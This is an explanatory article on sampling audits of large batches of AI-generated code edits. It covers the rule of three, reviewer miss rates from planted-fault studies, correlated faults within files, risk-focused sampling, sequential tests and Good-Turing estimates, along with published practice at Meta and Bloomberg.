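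Reading failed batches in full gives a different kind of protection, which Bell's inspectors began to use in 1927. Suppose a migration produces 1,000 edits a week. The auditor reads 300 of them and, if any is faulty, reads the rest and corrects every fault. If the auditor never overlooks a fault, the average share of edits that remain faulty can't exceed about 0.09 per cent, however bad the model is, because weeks with many faults usually get a full review and the other weeks have few faults to begin with. The share is highest when the model's fault rate is about 0.33 per cent, and at that rate the auditor has to read nearly two thirds of the batches in full.

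### What a clean sample rules out

Let *p* be the share of faulty edits in a large batch. A randomly drawn edit is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so a sample of *n* edits is entirely correct with probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
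```

If an auditor finds no faults in 300 random edits, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, at most one audit in 20 would find no faults. The 95 per cent describes how the method performs over many audits. The probability that this batch's fault rate is below 1 per cent also depends on how good the model's edits usually are.

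If the sample contains faults, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one fault and 6.3 for two. In a sample of 300 edits, the limit is then about 1.6 per cent for one fault and 2.1 per cent for two.

In a batch of 10,000 edits, a clean sample of 300 still allows about 100 faulty ones. Lowering that number quickly becomes expensive:

| What the auditor wants to rule out | Random edits to check, all correct |
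|---|---|
| About 100 or more faulty edits | 300 |
| Ten or more | About 2,600 |
| A single one | 9,500 |

The rule of three assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the batch, so the last two figures don't follow from it. If only one of 10,000 edits is faulty, a random sample of *n* edits includes it with probability *n*/10,000, so you need to check 9,500 edits for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. With ten faulty edits, the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰, which falls to 5 per cent at about 2,600 checks.

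At ten seconds an edit, 300 checks take 50 minutes and 2,600 take more than seven hours. A sampling audit can therefore quickly show whether a model makes a mistake in one edit out of 50, but it is poorly suited to establishing that a migration contains no mistakes.

### Faults that the reviewer misses

Dodge and Romig assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect, but code reviewers do. If a reviewer spots only 70 per cent of faults and finds none in a sample of 300 edits, the sample limits the share of edits with faults the reviewer would notice to 1 per cent. The limit on the share with any fault is 1/0.7 times as high, so for 10,000 edits it rises from about 100 faulty ones to about 142.

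Researchers have measured detection rates by planting faults in code and asking people to review it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment with 146 people, most of them working developers. Each reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws. One was SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker enter database commands through an input field. The other was a failure to check a quantity that the user supplies.

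In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two security flaws in a change that 150 people reviewed. An error message exposed sensitive information, and the program protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one found the flaw in the error message and seven found the use of MD5.

The table shows what a clean sample of 300 out of 10,000 edits would mean if an auditor found faults at these rates:

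| Planted fault | Reviewers who found it | Faulty edits that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | About 150 |
| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | About 190 |
| Unchecked quantity | 14 of 66 (21%) | About 470 |
| Revealing error message, no instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) | About 3,300 |

These rates are probably too low for simple edits. Someone checking that `warn` became `warning` and nothing else changed knows exactly what the result should look like, while the reviewers in these experiments had to notice a problem in unfamiliar code. For a test file that a model has rewritten for another library, the lower figures may be more accurate.

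Reviewers find far more when they are told what kind of problem to look for. Among the 117 reviewers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security problems, 46 per cent found the error message and 62 per cent found MD5. Giving some of them a checklist as well, in one version tailored to the change, made no significant difference. So an auditor of logger edits should look for the likely faults, which are altered messages and lost arguments.

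Auditors may also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Every change in the experiments contained a fault, whereas only one in 100 audited edits might. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching pictures for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. It is unclear whether the effect is as strong in code review, because reading a diff is quite different from searching a picture, but an auditor who has just read 200 correct edits is in a similar position to the people searching pictures that rarely contained a target.

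A company can measure its auditor's detection rate by mixing edits with known faults into the sample. If the auditor finds 35 of 50 planted faults, the best estimate of that rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could be as low as 55 per cent, which would raise the limit from 142 faulty edits to about 180. Edits that the same model got wrong in earlier runs would make better planted faults than invented ones because they are mistakes the model really makes.

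However, planting faults may not make the auditor more attentive. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than screening twice.

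If two people read the same sample and miss faults independently, detection rises from 70 to 91 per cent and the limit falls from 142 faulty edits to about 109. If the second person reads 300 different edits instead, the limit falls to about 71. This advantage depends on both people missing faults at random. Many of the reviewers who overlooked MD5 said they lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem. Reading more edits wouldn't have helped them, but a second reader with different expertise might have noticed it.

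### A model as the auditor

A language model could read all 10,000 edits, which would remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling but not the uncertainty about whether the model detects the bugs in what it reads. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with five Python functions at a time, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early, in every run. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular business, four AI reviewers from three model families found them in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on the bug and the model. Five functions are too few to give a reliable average, but reading more edits won't help a model catch a bug it never recognises.

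Giving the model's comments to a human auditor may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, either from scratch or starting from a review by ChatGPT. Both groups found a median of 50 per cent of the problems. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42 per cent on average, and the developers who received them kept most of the comments and found few of the other planted problems. The paper suggests showing the automated review only after the human has finished.

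For an audit, it makes more sense to have the model review every edit first, then give a person a random sample of the edits it passed, without its comments. The person's findings would measure what the model misses. There is less evidence about how people review code they know a model wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code labelled as model-written, some of it with planted faults, but deliberately didn't score whether they found them.

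### Several edits from the same file

An auditor can save time by reading ten edits in each of 30 files, since understanding a file takes longer than checking another edit in it. But one mistake about a file may lead the model to make several wrong edits there, so ten edits from one file give less information than ten from different files.

Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation between edits in the same file, which is 0 if faults are unrelated and 1 if every file is entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* edits from each file and a correlation of *r*, a sample of *n* edits is worth about this many independent ones:

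```text
n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81
```

If faults in the same file have a correlation of 0.3, the limit on the fault rate rises from 1 to about 3.6 per cent, or 360 edits in 10,000. If the reviewer also catches only 70 per cent of faults, the limit is about 5.2 per cent. The 0.3 is an assumption that a clean sample can't confirm, because it contains no faults to compare. In the worst case, a correlation of 1, the auditor has learned about only 30 files, and the limit is 9.5 per cent.

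Drawing 300 edits individually from the complete list avoids the adjustment. Faults may still cluster in a few files, but the rule of three depends only on the draw being random, so the limit stays at 1 per cent. However, the auditor has to get familiar with nearly 300 files. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) cites a study of 890 reviews in Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, in which reviews that covered more directories were less likely to catch security defects. Other things that make a change complicated may explain that difference, but it is still a reason to give the auditor more time for each edit.

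### Reading the dangerous and unusual edits first

A fault rate counts every fault equally. One edit that writes customers' passwords to a log could cost a company more than a thousand edits that drop a word from a message. If only one of the 10,000 edits logs passwords, a random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may not suit characteristics of vital importance when inspecting every piece is feasible.

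An auditor can spend part of the time on the riskiest code. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 edits are in code that handles payments or passwords. The auditor reads all 200 and a random 100 of the others. If the auditor finds no faults, there could still be about 290 faulty edits, compared with about 100 if all 300 had been chosen at random. But none of them would be in the sensitive code, apart from any the auditor overlooked. For most companies, this is better than choosing all 300 at random.

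Sorting the edits by pattern can lower the limit. A program might find that 9,000 edits make exactly the expected replacement, 900 also rearrange the arguments, and 100 do something else. With the same 300 readings, the auditor can check all 100 unusual edits and a random 200 of the 900. If the auditor finds no faults, at most 11 faulty edits remain in those two groups.

The auditor still has to trust the 9,000 edits that have the right form, and some of these may be on objects that only look like loggers, such as the company's own `logger` class in the earlier example. Reading another 100 at random and finding no faults would show only that the fault rate is probably below about 3 per cent, so most of the auditor's confidence in this group has to come from understanding the program that sorted the edits. Thirty edits were enough for the codemod in the earlier ten-pattern calculation, but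 a model's edits vary within a pattern, so each pattern needs a larger sample.

If the auditor reads a larger fraction of some groups than of others, the raw share of faults in the sample no longer estimates the share in the batch. The auditor has to weight each fault by the number of edits it represents. A fault among the 200 edits read from the group of 900 counts as 4.5, while a fault in the fully read group counts as one.

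Corchero and colleagues considered groups of about 20 repositories or fewer too small to justify special automation at Bloomberg. Sampling also saves little work in groups this small, because reviewers would have to check 19 of 20 migrations to rule out a single faulty one with 95 per cent confidence.

### Stopping early

An auditor who accepts only samples with no faults can stop at the first fault. If 5 per cent of the edits are faulty, the auditor will find one after reading about 20 edits on average. An auditor who allows an occasional fault needs a more careful rule. An early example is Dodge and Romig's double sampling, where an inspector draws a second sample only if the first is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

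A sequential test extends this idea by reconsidering the decision after every edit. The best-known kind is the sequential probability ratio test of the statistician Abraham Wald. The company first chooses an acceptable fault rate, say 0.1 per cent, and an unacceptable one, say 1 per cent. The auditor keeps a running score, which measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results so far:

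```text
faulty edit:    add ln(0.01 / 0.001)  = 2.30
correct edit:   add ln(0.99 / 0.999)  = −0.00905

accept the batch at −2.94, reject it at +2.94
```

The limits are the logarithms of 0.05/0.95 and 0.95/0.05, which keep the chance of either wrong decision at about 5 per cent. With these settings, the auditor accepts the batch after 326 correct edits in a row. A single fault delays acceptance until the 581st edit, and the auditor rejects the batch if a second fault appears within the first 185 edits. If the true fault rate is 5 per cent, the auditor will usually reject the batch after reading about 40 edits.

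The company has to set the two rates before the audit starts, and the auditor has to read the edits in random order. If the auditor reads the files alphabetically and stops when the score is good enough, the audit covers only the files that come first alphabetically.

### Patterns that haven't appeared yet

A sample also gives evidence about kinds of edit that the auditor hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of patterns that appear exactly once:

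```text
share of remaining edits with an unseen pattern ≈ patterns seen once / sample size

= 6 / 300 = 2%
```

Any of the 300 sampled edits could have been the last one drawn. That edit would have shown the auditor a new pattern only if the pattern occurred nowhere else in the sample, which is true of six edits. The next edit therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of showing a new pattern, and about 194 of the 9,700 unread edits probably belong to patterns the auditor hasn't seen. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six such patterns, and anything from about 1 to 4 per cent would be plausible.

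For a codemod, this roughly measures the remaining risk. If the script handles every observed pattern correctly and the patterns capture everything that matters to its rules, only the 194 can contain faults. When a model makes the edits directly, the other 9,506 may contain faults too.

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the auditor defines a pattern. If only identical edits share a pattern, a model that rewords each message could produce 300 patterns in 300 edits. The estimated share of edits with patterns missing from the sample would then be 100 per cent, a sign that the edits have too little in common for patterns to help. If a program can recognise the patterns, it can list them for the whole batch and no estimate is necessary. Good–Turing is more useful for distinctions that need human judgment, such as whether a log message is meant for customers, engineers or another program.

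### Audits in practice

Published random audits of large batches of model edits seem rare. Covey-Brandt describes samples taken at Airbnb, but the engineers chose files with a known problem, so the samples can't be used to bound the fault rate in the files that passed. Corchero and colleagues say that Bloomberg's success rates are descriptive figures without confidence intervals.

Meta's RADAR applies a related idea by checking a runbook's history over the previous 60 days. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that a runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if it caused no production incidents in that time, has low rates of reverts and rejections, and has enough submitted diffs "to establish statistical confidence". They don't say how many diffs are enough.

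A runbook that submits ten diffs a day accumulates 600 in 60 days. If none causes an incident, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about one in 200 on its incident rate. At 2,000 diffs a day, the bound is about one in 40,000. The smaller runbook could therefore have a much higher incident rate, even though neither has caused an incident. These bounds also assume that a runbook's future diffs will resemble its past ones.

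A company can also audit a migration after it has finished. Code owners at Bloomberg merged 698 of the model-assisted changes to the C++ build system. If an engineer reread a random sample of 300 and found nothing wrong, Bloomberg could be 95 per cent confident that no more than five of the 698 were faulty, provided the engineer didn't overlook any faults. Merge rates and speed-ups don't measure how many merged changes are faulty.
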